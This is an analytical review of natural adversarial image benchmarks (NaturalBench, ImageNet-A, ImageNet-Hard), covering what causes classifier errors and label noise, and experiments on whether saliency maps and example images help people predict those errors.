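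The pairing is meant to defeat models that answer without using the image. Such a model gives the same answer to a question for both photographs, so it is right for exactly one of them. In MME, an older benchmark, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time. After training on the questions and answers from half of each of six older benchmarks, GPT-3.5 did much better than chance on the other halves without seeing any images, but the same training on NaturalBench left it no better than chance.

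Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found a related weakness in older benchmarks. One of these, POPE, asks whether an object is present in an image. When they blacked out the object in images that contained it, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 90% of the time, compared with 96% for the intact images. The model could usually guess from the rest of the scene. NaturalBench makes this kind of guessing harder because its paired photographs often show similar scenes.

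Under group accuracy, the strictest NaturalBench score, a model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both images. Random guessing achieves this one time in 16.

| | Single answers | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 79.9% | 36.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 14.8% |
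| Random guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o, the best model in the original comparison, was 52.5 points behind people in group accuracy, which counts a group as correct only if all four answers are right. The researchers later added o3, which was 37 points behind. On single answers, o3 is only 11.4 points behind. If o3's errors were independent, it would get all four answers right $0.861^4$ of the time, or 55%, almost exactly its actual score. LLaVA-1.5 would get 23% by the same calculation but scores only 14.8%, which suggests that it often repeats an answer when the image changes.

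Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from models favouring certain answers, such as "yes". For each group, they adjusted the threshold between the two possible answers so that the model gave each one twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. Some of this gain comes from chance, because the rule raises the odds of guessing all four answers correctly from one in 16 to one in six. The rule also requires knowing that the answers are balanced, which a model answering a single question would not know. Even allowing for both effects, GPT-4o could often tell which image fitted a question better when its separate answers were wrong.

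Unlike ImageNet-A, NaturalBench does not guarantee a score of zero for any tested model, because the models that selected its pairs only match images with captions. But many tested models use CLIP's image network, so they may share its weaknesses. This effect seems small among three models that use the same language model, Qwen2-7B. Molmo, which uses CLIP's image network, has a group accuracy of 26.7%, compared with 28.8% for LLaVA-OneVision and 29.1% for Qwen2-VL, which use other image networks. This comparison is rough because the three models were also trained differently.

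Training on the photographs also seems to help less on NaturalBench than it could on ImageNet-A, because a caption does not directly answer NaturalBench's questions. InternLM-XC2-7B had trained on images from one of the two photograph collections that supplied the English set, but its group accuracy was only 26.5%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on half of NaturalBench raised its group accuracy on the other half by about 10 points, whereas fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A had not helped. This may be because a tendency to repeat "yes" is a single bias that training can correct, while the errors in ImageNet-A have many causes.

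Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, tested 11 small open models on NaturalBench. They report accuracy on single answers, so their figures are comparable only with the first column of the table. The best model, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL-3.0, scored 79.8%, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL in the earlier comparison. InternVL-3.5, the successor to InternVL-3.0, scored 71.4%, although it did better on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images.

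## What in the images causes the errors

Researchers have looked through thousands of natural adversarial images and noted the features that recur, but a feature can recur without causing errors. Better evidence comes from changing a photograph, usually by cropping it, and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

### Failure types in ImageNet-A

After viewing tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of mistake. Classifiers seemed to apply some labels too broadly. They labelled bicycles and circles "tricycle", keyboards and calculators "digital clock", and thin lines spreading out from a point "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders). With some dragonflies, they appeared to rely too heavily on colour and texture. They also seemed to associate classes with common surroundings, such as hummingbirds with feeders, shovels with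 snow, nails with wood, and capuchin monkeys with leafy branches. Their predictions for a swimming alligator varied erratically from frame to frame and included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

These examples illustrate kinds of mistakes, but the paper doesn't report how often each kind occurs. ImageNet-A can't be used to estimate those frequencies, because its makers limited repeated confusions and picked the final photographs by hand. One photograph can also fit several descriptions. If a classifier labels another small bird at a feeder "hummingbird", the error may come from the feeder or from the bird's shape.

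The alligator example is more informative than most because the classifier's answer changes while the animal stays the same. This shows that the classifier is unstable, but not why. Hendrycks and colleagues also edited the colours of one photograph that a classifier had confidently labelled "banana", and the classifier then gave the right answer. Colour clearly mattered there, but one photograph is little evidence about the rest. Texture is unlikely to be the main problem, because training a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures raised its ImageNet-A score by only 0.13 points.

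### Removing the background

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, tested whether the background causes the errors. They first compared ImageNet and ImageNet-A photographs of stingrays and red foxes. The ImageNet-A photographs had more clutter, smaller objects and less typical settings, such as stingrays lying on the shore. The researchers then used Grad-CAM, a saliency method, on 100 random ImageNet-A photographs to highlight the regions that most influenced a ResNeXt-50 network. In about 70% of the photographs the network misclassified, the highlighted region did not overlap the object.

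That is suggestive, but it relies on the saliency maps being accurate, and the researchers judged the overlap by eye. Two of their three published examples also involve predictions outside ImageNet-A's 200 classes. The network labeled a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench" and a snake on stony ground "stone wall". A network restricted to the 200 classes cannot make these predictions, and the maps don't show what would determine its prediction instead.

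Li and colleagues next used object detectors, which propose regions that might contain an object and classify each one separately. This reduces the influence of the rest of the scene. They trained the detectors on ImageNet photographs with boxes marking the objects, and took the class of the most confident detection as the answer. Ten volunteers also cropped the objects in ImageNet-A by hand so that the researchers could run ordinary classifiers on the crops.

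| Classifier | Whole photograph | Whole photograph, larger input | Inside a detector | Hand-cropped object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 3.91% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 7.43% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17% | 15.32% | 22.17% | 38.03% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | – | 38.09% | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | – | 44.7% | 53.95% | 59.63% |

The detectors took in more pixels than most of the classifiers, so the second column gives the fairer comparison. By that comparison, detection added between 6 and 15 points. For the first three networks, some of this gain could come from the detectors' extra training on the 200 classes. The EfficientNet results largely avoid that problem because Li and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and ran it on 20 regions proposed by another network. This still added 8 to 9 points.

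Hand-cropping helped more, but the volunteers knew the labels, so their crops also indicated which object was labeled. Some of ResNet-50's gain may come from how the photographs were selected. They were all ones ResNet-50 had misclassified, so its accuracy started at zero, and almost any change to such a set will produce some correct answers. This effect seems small, since combining ResNet-50's answers over zoomed-out versions, which change the picture without isolating the object, gives an accuracy of only 2% to 3%, according to *ImageNet-Hard*.

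The background therefore causes some of the errors, but most remain after cropping. ResNet-50 still misclassified three quarters of the cropped objects. If a score of 90% is normal for these classes, cropping closed about a third of the gap to that score for both ResNeXt-101 and EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp.

Removing the background from ordinary photographs makes classifiers less accurate. When Volkov and colleagues cropped validation images to the largest marked object, the accuracy of eight recent models fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. Taesiri and colleagues report in *ImageNet-Hard* that ResNet-50 can classify about 6% of ordinary images correctly with the object masked out, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Backgrounds that usually help a classifier will sometimes mislead it, and selecting only misclassified images gathers those cases.

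### Background and object size

Cropping an object and resizing it to fill the network's input removes the background and enlarges the object. Li and colleagues tried to separate these effects by grouping the crops by size and giving ResNet-50 each group at roughly the object's original scale, then at twice that scale.

| Object's longer side, as a share of the picture | Photographs | Accuracy near original size | Accuracy at double that size |
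|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 118 | 0.85% | 6.78% |
| All | 7,373 | 16.94% | 27.03% |

They attribute the rise from 0% to 16.94% mainly to removing the background, and the further rise to 25.17%, when every crop filled the standard input, mainly to the larger objects. This division is approximate. The network accepted only certain input sizes, so a crop "near original size" could be almost twice as large as the original. But some inputs were only 14 pixels wide, much smaller than any the network had trained on, which probably lowered its accuracy.

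ResNet-50 still gets about 86% of the largest objects wrong at double size. These objects gain little from enlargement and leave less background to remove, so the errors must have other causes, such as an unusual pose, a misleading texture or, in some cases, a wrong label. Size matters much more for small objects, and doubling the scale more than tripled accuracy for those that fill between 1/16 and 1/8 of the picture.

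A cleaner test would start from ordinary photographs and deliberately change the object's size or position. *Corner Cases* (2025) introduces ImageNet variants for measuring how reliance on the background depends on object size and position. The variants rely on bounding boxes, so an unboxed object can remain in what should be pure background.

### 324 crops of each photograph

Taesiri and colleagues examined cropping more systematically by resizing each photograph to 36 scales, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each scale, they divided the picture into a three-by-three grid and took a crop of 224 by 224 pixels around the centre of each cell, called an anchor, adding black borders where the picture was too small. They counted a photograph as classifiable if the network correctly labelled at least one of the resulting 324 versions.

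By that standard, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.21% to 66.68%. On ordinary validation images it rose from 75.75% to 96.78%, and even AlexNet reached 90%. Only 0.39% of the ordinary images were misclassified by every ImageNet-trained network on every crop. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of the progress since AlexNet may have come from networks learning where to look in an image, more than from getting better at recognizing its contents.

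These figures show that a helpful crop exists, but not that a classifier could find it. The procedure uses an oracle, meaning that it consults the true label to pick the best of 324 answers, and the other 323 can be wrong at no cost. Someone who guesses at random among $C$ classes is right at least once in $N$ tries with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^{N}.$$

Random guessing among 200 classes has an 80% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 324 tries, which is higher than ResNet-50's score. The comparison is a little unfair to ResNet-50, because it often gives the same answer for overlapping crops and so makes fewer distinct guesses. With the 36 most useful crops, it reached 55.68%, compared with about 17% for random guesses, so the crops do contain real evidence, though the oracle score exaggerates how much.

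CLIP's result also shows the exaggeration. CLIP reached 98.45% on ImageNet-A with the oracle, although Guo's volunteer found about 10% of the labels wrong. Even if only 5% are wrong, CLIP must have predicted the dataset's incorrect label on at least one crop of most mislabelled photographs, and the oracle counted each of those photographs as a success.

Without the label, a classifier has to combine its answers by some fixed rule. Taesiri and colleagues tried taking each class's highest confidence across the zoomed-in crops, and also tried averaging the confidences:

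| Network | Standard crop | Oracle, 324 crops | Highest confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.75% | 42.23% | 4.65% | 3.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 66.68% | 16.11% | 6.23% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.64% | 78.03% | 24.69% | 14.29% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28% | 98.45% | 76.57% | 68.16% |

Zooming in without the oracle still helps, but ResNet-50 gains only about a quarter as much as it does with the oracle. A more elaborate method, MEMO, adjusts the network for each test photograph to make its combined prediction across 16 altered versions more confident. When the altered versions were random zoomed-in crops, MEMO raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to only 1.31%.

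### Centre bias

When Taesiri and colleagues restricted crops to one anchor position at a time, the centre gave the best results on every dataset. It beat the worst position by 1 to 5 points on most datasets, but by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and about 23 on ObjectNet. They attribute ObjectNet's centre bias to the long, narrow shape of smartphone pictures. For ImageNet-A, a likely reason is that people centre a distant animal in the frame, and the filter then favours small objects.

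Enlarging each ImageNet-A photograph and cropping its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, nearly as much as combining many crops did. A new model could therefore improve on ImageNet-A by learning to focus on the centre of the image, without getting any better at recognising unusual objects. The same is true of ObjectNet, which is meant to test unusual viewpoints and settings.

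CLIP's accuracy, by contrast, fell on both datasets whenever the researchers zoomed in or out from the centre. They suggest that CLIP already does something equivalent to zooming internally. It may also need the surroundings to identify an object, and the results are consistent with either explanation.

### ImageNet-Hard

To find images that are difficult for reasons other than framing, Taesiri and colleagues collected those that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified on all 324 crops. They searched ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, and collections of sketches, artistic renditions and artificially corrupted pictures. At most about 116 of the images could come from ImageNet-A, because CLIP classified the other 98.45% of its photographs correctly on at least one crop.

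The search produced 13,925 images. The researchers removed 295 that were obviously unusable, including some that were entirely black. They flagged another 3,133 as doubtful and removed 2,280 after students checked the labels. They also dropped 370 from classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "tub" and "bathtub". The remaining 10,980 images form ImageNet-Hard, on which a model chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

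EfficientNet-L2, which uses 800 by 800 pixel images, had the best original score at 39.00%, compared with 88.40% on ordinary ImageNet images. ResNet-50 scored 14.74% and AlexNet 7.34%. CLIP scored 1.86%, and a version of it with a higher input resolution scored 2.02%. AlexNet outscored the far stronger CLIP, as weaker models usually do when the stronger model was used to select the images. All these scores date from 2023.

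The errors on these images have mixed causes, and better framing can't fix all of them, at least for CLIP. GPT-3.5 compared EfficientNet-L2's wrong answers with the labels and classified 39.4% of the pairs as closely related, such as "bucket" and "barrel". The other 60.6% were further apart in meaning, such as "llama" and "plectrum". GPT-3.5 was given only the names, so these figures describe the confusions but don't explain them. Taesiri and colleagues estimated from manual inspection that 14.7% of the labels were still noisy after the cleaning.

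### Human accuracy

If people also misclassify a photograph, the cause may be the picture or its label rather than a weakness specific to classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate graduate students' accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%, but they don't describe a test behind that estimate or say how many people or photographs were involved.

Li and colleagues ran a small test of human accuracy on a modified version of ImageNet-A. They removed photographs with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 could classify after cropping. They then cropped the remaining 3,286 so that objects took up about as much of the picture as in ImageNet. Four adults studied 600 training images, and two of them went on to the test after scoring at least 90% on ordinary validation images. They scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of the cropped photographs. The best classifier, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, scored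 49.57% on all 3,286.

The two people made largely different mistakes. Both were wrong on only 47 of the 600 photographs (7.8%), so at least one of them could identify the object in most cases. Their error consistency works out at about 0.18, compared with around 0.7 for the ResNet-18 variants that Meding and colleagues trained. Many of the human errors probably came from lapses or unfamiliar class names. If a photograph is mislabelled, both people should normally be marked wrong, so 7.8% is also a rough upper limit on labelling errors in this subset. Given the uncertainty in both figures, this is compatible with Guo's figure of 10% for ImageNet-A as a whole.

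Several models from 2025 score above 90% on ImageNet-A, but estimates of human accuracy are too rough to show whether those models recognise its objects better than people do.

### Errors that belong to the labels

Before testing the hand-cropped photographs, Li and colleagues discarded 127 that contained objects from several classes or that the volunteers couldn't recognise even when told the label. One image labelled as an ambulance contained no ambulance, and some apparent cucumber slices were eyeshades. The discarded images make up only 1.7% of ImageNet-A, far below Guo's estimate of the share of wrong labels. But these volunteers started from the label and looked for a matching object, which makes it easier to accept a doubtful match.

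In their 2026 re-annotation of ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues rejected the original label for about 12% of the validation images, slightly more than the 11.1% that Guo worked with. These include 1,886 images that contain no object from any ImageNet class. A third of all validation images show objects from more than one class.

EVA-02, the most accurate classifier they tested, made 4,635 errors by the original labels. The published accuracies imply that in about 1,400 of these, or 30%, the annotators rejected the original label and accepted EVA-02's answer. For GPT-5.4, which made about 14,300 such errors, the share is 13%. As in Guo's replay, the more accurate model has the larger share. These shares could be somewhat too high, because the annotators could see suggestions from other models, which may have made them more likely to accept such answers.

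A model can also match a label that is wrong. By the same kind of calculation, EVA-02 matched the original label on about three quarters of the 1,886 images with no ImageNet object, while GPT-5.4 matched it on about 40%. EVA-02 trained on ImageNet and has presumably learned some of its recurring labelling mistakes. ResNet-50 may have learned some too. If so, it would have matched some wrong labels in Guo's replay, and the filter would have removed those images. ImageNet-A's labels came from users of other websites, and ResNet-50 couldn't have learned those users' mistakes from ImageNet. ImageNet-A's filter may therefore have let through a larger share of the wrong labels, which the students then had to catch.

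Even careful relabelling leaves errors among the images where a model disagrees with the new labels. Kisel and colleagues had annotators review images on which GPT-4o contradicted their new labels, without telling them which answer came from which source. For disputed images with a single label, the annotators kept the label about half the time and otherwise replaced it with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it.

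## The experiment comparing saliency maps and examples on natural adversarial images

People who recognise the object in a photograph tend to predict that a classifier will too, which makes its errors on natural adversarial images hard to anticipate. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested whether saliency maps or example images help people predict such errors. Both helped, and maps helped more. But much of the improvement seems to come from people becoming more suspicious of the classifier in general, including when it was right.

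### People expect the classifier to agree with them

The experiment followed a larger one from the same laboratory, reported in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 631 people recruited online. They told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes, and asked them to guess which of two categories it would choose for each of 150 ordinary ImageNet photographs. The classifier was right on 50 of these and wrong on 100. For the errors, the options were the true category and the classifier's wrong answer. Participants received no feedback on their guesses.

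The measure was fidelity, meaning how often a person correctly predicts the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is right. Yang and colleagues compared their participants with imaginary people who follow a simple rule:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every object and assumes the classifier does too | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
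| Participants with no explanation | 85.26% | 32.54% | 49.83% |
| Participants with maps and helpful examples | 78.90% | 43.98% | 55.04% |

Without an explanation, participants most resembled the first row. The researchers call this belief projection, because people use their own judgement of the picture to predict the classifier's. In support, they found that being familiar with the two categories made people better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors.

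Trust in the classifier could also explain the familiarity result. Someone who assumes the classifier is right still has to know the right answer to predict its output, and is more likely to know it for familiar categories. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) later found evidence of projection in a different kind of task. People's predictions of a generative AI's choices followed their own choices about as strongly as their predictions of other people's choices did. With image classifiers, trust and projection both lead people to pick the true category and miss the error.

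Explanations raised fidelity by about 11 points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 6 when it was right. Across all 15 versions of the experiment, Yang and colleagues found that maps improved predictions of errors but worsened predictions of correct answers. Adding examples made no significant difference to either on average. Carefully chosen examples led to better predictions than randomly chosen ones when the classifier was right, but not when it was wrong.

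### Choosing four examples by Bayesian Teaching

Both experiments chose their explanations by Bayesian Teaching, which treats an explanation as a lesson. A teacher has a model of how a learner reasons, and picks the evidence most likely to lead that learner to a particular conclusion. Here the conclusion is whatever the classifier answered, even if the answer is wrong. Folke and colleagues chose the examples for each photograph as follows:

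1. Take the photograph $x$, the classifier's answer $c$ and an alternative category.
2. Draw 200 candidate sets of training images. Each set $D$ contains two images from category $c$ and two from the alternative.
3. Train a learner model on a candidate set, then calculate the probability that it assigns the photograph to $c$.
4. Accept the first set that gives a probability above 0.8, and show participants its four images.

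The learner model is a modified ResNet-50. Its convolutional layers stay fixed, but its last layer chooses between two categories instead of 1,000. That layer has a probability distribution over its weights $W$ instead of a single value for each. The distribution starts from what ResNet-50 learned on the whole of ImageNet, and training on the four images updates it. The learner's probability is an average over the updated distribution:

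$$P_{\text{learner}}(c \mid D, x) = \int P(c \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid D)\, dW \approx \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=1}^{100} P(c \mid x, W_m).$$

The researchers approximated the updated distribution with a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights, then drew 100 samples of the weights, $W_m$, from it. They reset the learner before trying each candidate set, so what it learned from one set did not affect the next.

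Bayesian Teaching evaluates four images together by their effect on the learner, whereas nearest-neighbour explanations pick training images for their similarity to the photograph. Bayesian Teaching also includes images from the category the classifier rejected, so that a person can compare the two categories.

The 0.8 rule selects an adequate set rather than the best of the 200. A bigger concern is that the learner uses ResNet-50's own features. Folke and colleagues call this a useful but simplifying assumption, since ResNet-50 learned from labels supplied by people. The assumption is least plausible for photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies but people classify correctly. For example, four pictures might easily lead a copy of ResNet-50 to classify an accordion as a vacuum cleaner, even though a person can still recognize the accordion.

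The earlier experiment gives some evidence of this problem. Yang and colleagues compared the learner's probability for each set of examples with people's predictions. Higher probability went with higher fidelity when the classifier was right, but there was no detectable relationship when it was wrong. The learner was therefore poor at predicting which examples would help people with the classifier's errors, the cases Folke and colleagues most wanted to explain.

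### Averaging 1,000 masks into a saliency map

The saliency maps come from the same idea, with parts of the photograph taking the place of training images. The researchers generated 1,000 random masks with smooth, blob-like patterns that hid most of the picture. They applied each mask $m_i$ to the photograph and recorded $Q(c \mid x, m_i)$, the probability that ResNet-50 gave its original answer $c$ to what was left. The map is the average of the masks, weighted by those probabilities:

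$$\text{map} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{1000} m_i \, Q(c \mid x, m_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{1000} Q(c \mid x, m_i)}.$$

Suppose a region is visible in half of the masks and hidden in the rest. If the classifier's probability for "flagpole" averages 0.6 when the region is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden, the region gets a value of $0.6/(0.6 + 0.1)$, or 0.86. A region that does not affect the probability gets 0.5.

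Averaging also avoids highlighting too little. In a photograph of seven goldfish, a mask that reveals any one fish may be enough for the classifier to label the image "goldfish", so the single best mask could show only one fish, whereas the average shows all seven. Yang and colleagues note that the formula is the same as in RISE, an existing saliency method, and that the two methods differ only in how they sample masks. Results for these maps are therefore also informative about RISE, which other researchers use.

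A saliency map does not show which label the classifier chose. In one trial of the earlier experiment, the classifier had labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole". The map gave more weight to the barn's weathervane than to the building, which could suggest to a participant that the classifier had not answered "barn".

### The 89 trials

Folke and colleagues picked 30 of ImageNet-A's 200 classes, from ones ResNet-50 usually recognises to ones it often gets wrong. For each class they drew three photographs at random: an ordinary ImageNet image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, another that it misclassified, and an ImageNet-A image. As before, participants chose between two categories, one of which was the correct one. The other was ResNet-50's answer if it had misclassified the image, or the category it most often confuses with the correct one if it had not.

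Bayesian Teaching found no acceptable examples for one standard error, so the researchers dropped that error, which left 89 trials. They randomly assigned 160 participants to four groups of 40. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw examples and one saw both. The group that saw both had the most to take in, because the example images also had saliency maps.

In the earlier experiment, people had to predict the answers of a ResNet-50 with a replacement final layer, but the saliency maps came from the ordinary ResNet-50. Folke and colleagues corrected this by using the ordinary network for both, so their maps explain the classifier that gave the answers.

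### How often people predicted the classifier correctly

The published results are coefficients from a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct prediction. If $p$ is the probability of predicting the classifier's answer correctly, the log-odds are

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}}.$$

For ImageNet-A errors with no explanation, $L$ is −1.06, which corresponds to a probability of 26%. The coefficient for maps is 1.01, which brings $L$ to −0.05 and the probability to 49%. Adding up the other coefficients in the same way gives the rest of the table:

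| | ImageNet-A errors | Standard errors | Correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

These probabilities are for a typical participant and a typical target category, not averages over the whole group. The regression includes a separate baseline for each participant and each category, and the probabilities in the table use the average of each. Such probabilities tend to be further from 50% than group averages, so the 97% probably overstates how often the whole group was right.

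Guessing gives 50%, and no group did better than that on either kind of error. Even with maps, the best explanation, a typical participant failed to predict about half of the classifier's errors on ImageNet-A. This does not mean that participants were merely guessing, since guessing would also give only 50% on the images the classifier got right.

Maps clearly helped more than examples on adversarial images, but the paper overstates the difference. It calls the improvement from maps "about four times larger", but the coefficients are 1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples, a ratio of 2.2. In percentage points, the improvements are about 23 and 10, a ratio of 2.4.

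People who saw both saliency maps and examples did slightly worse on images the classifier got wrong than people who saw only maps, and noticeably worse on images it got right. They may have had too much to look at, or the examples may have distracted them from the most useful map, the one for the photograph itself. The experiment did not record where people looked, so it cannot show which was the cause.

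### Better discrimination or more suspicion

A person can catch more of the classifier's errors by becoming better at telling when it is wrong, or just by suspecting it more often. Suspecting it more often also produces more false alarms on images it classifies correctly.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, show why this matters for studies of people working with AI. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, and gave some participants recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations did not significantly change overall accuracy or people's ability to tell a real theme from a false one. But they lowered how much evidence people needed to answer "yes", which changed the kinds of mistakes people made.

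Benk and Miller separate the two effects with signal detection theory. In this experiment, let $H$ be the share of the classifier's errors on which people predict an error, and let $F$ be the share of its correct answers on which they do. Discrimination is the distance between $H$ and $F$ after a suitable rescaling, and the threshold depends on their average. Using log-odds for the rescaling, since the regression already does, gives

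$$\text{gap} = L(H) - L(F), \qquad \text{threshold} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(H) + L(F)\big].$$

A larger gap means better discrimination, and a lower threshold means more suspicion. With no explanation, $L(H)$ is −1.06 for ImageNet-A errors and $L(F)$ is −3.58, so the gap is 2.52. The figures below are a recalculation from the published coefficients, not results that Folke and colleagues report, and they have no confidence intervals:

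| | Gap, ImageNet-A errors | Gap, standard errors | Threshold, ImageNet-A errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.52 | 2.61 | 2.32 |
| Maps | 2.83 | 2.63 | 1.47 |
| Examples | 1.43 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Both | 1.86 | 1.53 | 1.05 |

All three kinds of explanation made people more suspicious. Saliency maps improved discrimination slightly on ImageNet-A errors and barely at all on standard errors, while examples made it worse on both.

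With maps, people wrongly predicted errors on 5.3% of correctly classified images, up from 2.7% without them. If suspicion had risen by that much and the gap had stayed the same, people would have predicted 41% of ImageNet-A errors and 43% of standard errors. They actually predicted 49% and 44%. By this calculation, the rise in suspicion explains about 15 of the 23 percentage points that maps added on ImageNet-A errors, and nearly all of the 16 points on standard errors.

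The division depends on the choice of scale. Rescaling with the normal curve, as Benk and Miller do, attributes about 12 points for errors on ImageNet-A images and 5 points for errors on standard images to better discrimination. The calculation also relies on few false alarms. 2.7% of 30 correct images is less than one per person, so a few careless clicks could shift the result. The rise from 26% to 49% overstates how informative the maps were, though it would be wrong to conclude that they did nothing for discrimination.

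The larger experiment by Yang and colleagues shows a similar pattern. The same formula, applied to its average fidelities, gives a gap of 1.03 with no explanation and 1.08 with maps and helpful examples. Greater suspicion alone would have produced almost all of the improvement in predicting errors.

The poor result for examples is more surprising, since Yang and colleagues had found that good examples help people confirm correct answers. A likely reason is the choice of classes. In the earlier experiment, examples helped with correct answers when the categories were unfamiliar, such as two similar breeds of terrier, but lowered fidelity when people already knew the categories. ImageNet-A leaves out most such fine distinctions, so participants probably had little to learn from the examples. The examples also showed the category that ResNet-50 most often confuses with the right one, which may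 have made a mistake seem more plausible.

### A second experiment with the same photographs

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) reran part of the experiment with new participants and a preregistered plan. They used the same 89 photographs and compared 41 people who saw no explanation with 46 who saw saliency maps. The maps raised average fidelity from 33% to 47% on images the classifier got wrong and lowered it from 86% to 83% on images it got right.

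This confirms the main result for maps and is more favorable to them on discrimination. The gap rises from 1.11 to 1.47, again without a confidence interval. The figures with no explanation are also closer to 50% than the 26%, 27% and 97% calculated above, as expected of group averages, though the two experiments also had different participants.

Saliency maps raised fidelity by 8 points on average, but the effect varied widely across images, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The maps lowered fidelity on 33 of the 89 images.

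The researchers proposed a theory of how people read a map, which helps explain these failures. They suggest that people compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each category. To test this, they asked other participants to outline the important regions of each photograph, 65 people for the true category and 72 for the alternative. They then measured the similarity $s$ between the classifier's map and the average drawing for each category. For two categories $c$ and $c'$, their model amounts to

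$$\ln\frac{P(c \mid \text{map}, x)}{P(c' \mid \text{map}, x)} = \ln\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} + \lambda\,(s_c - s_{c'}).$$

The first term on the right is what people in the group without an explanation believed. The second term shifts that belief towards the category whose drawing looks more like the map, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the shift. In one trial, people without a map leaned towards "toaster", and the map shifted belief to the classifier's actual answer, "quill".

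The model's predictions of fidelity for individual images had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured values. Some of that correlation comes from the first term, which already includes other people's answers about the same photograph. But the predictions were significantly worse without the second term, so the comparison with people's own drawings also seems to help predict fidelity.

On this account, a map helps people spot an error only if it looks wrong for the true category. The map can therefore lead people to accept a wrong answer when the classifier focuses on the right object but mislabels it, and to reject a right answer when the classifier relies on an odd part of the scene. Mislabeling the right object may be common, since the highlighted region overlapped the object in about 30% of the errors that Li and colleagues inspected, although they used a different network and a different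 saliency method.

### Natural adversarial images and standard errors

Folke and colleagues also tested whether errors on natural adversarial images are harder for people to anticipate than standard errors. With no explanation, there was hardly any difference (26% and 27%), as belief projection would predict if people could recognise the objects in both kinds of image.

Maps helped more on ImageNet-A errors, and Folke and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant. They suggest that ResNet-50 tends to rely on stranger features in adversarial photographs and that maps expose this. They did not measure how strange the highlighted features were, so this explanation is still a guess, but it is reasonable because Li and colleagues often found the highlighted region away from the object.

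The difference itself may not hold for other photographs. Maps added about 23 points on ImageNet-A errors and 16 on standard errors, a difference of 7. The regression allows some participants and target categories to be harder than others, but it does not allow maps to help more on some images than on others, which the second experiment showed they do. If the effect of a map varies between images with a standard deviation of 17 points, then drawing 30 images of one kind and 29 of the other gives the difference a standard error of about

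$$17\sqrt{\frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{29}} \approx 4.4 \text{ points}.$$

A 7-point difference is only about one and a half times that. The calculation is rough, because the 17-point figure includes correctly classified images and some noise from the participants. Still, a different sample of photographs could plausibly have shown no difference. In their pilot work, Yang, Folke and Shafto found no clear distinction between the two kinds of error and treated them as one.

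The researchers matched the true categories across the three types of image but not the wrong answers, so the standard errors and ImageNet-A errors differed in more than the photograph. For accordions, ResNet-50 had answered "vacuum" on the standard error and "breastplate" on the ImageNet-A error. A participant may find one of these answers easier to believe than the other, regardless of the picture. A larger experiment could match the pairs of true and wrong categories, or at least ask people how plausible each wrong answer seems.

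Some of the 26% and 27% may also reflect wrong or ambiguous labels instead of any insight into the classifier. If a photograph's official label is wrong and ResNet-50's label is right, someone who assumes the classifier's label will match their own will correctly predict a supposed error. The same can happen when a photograph contains objects from both categories.

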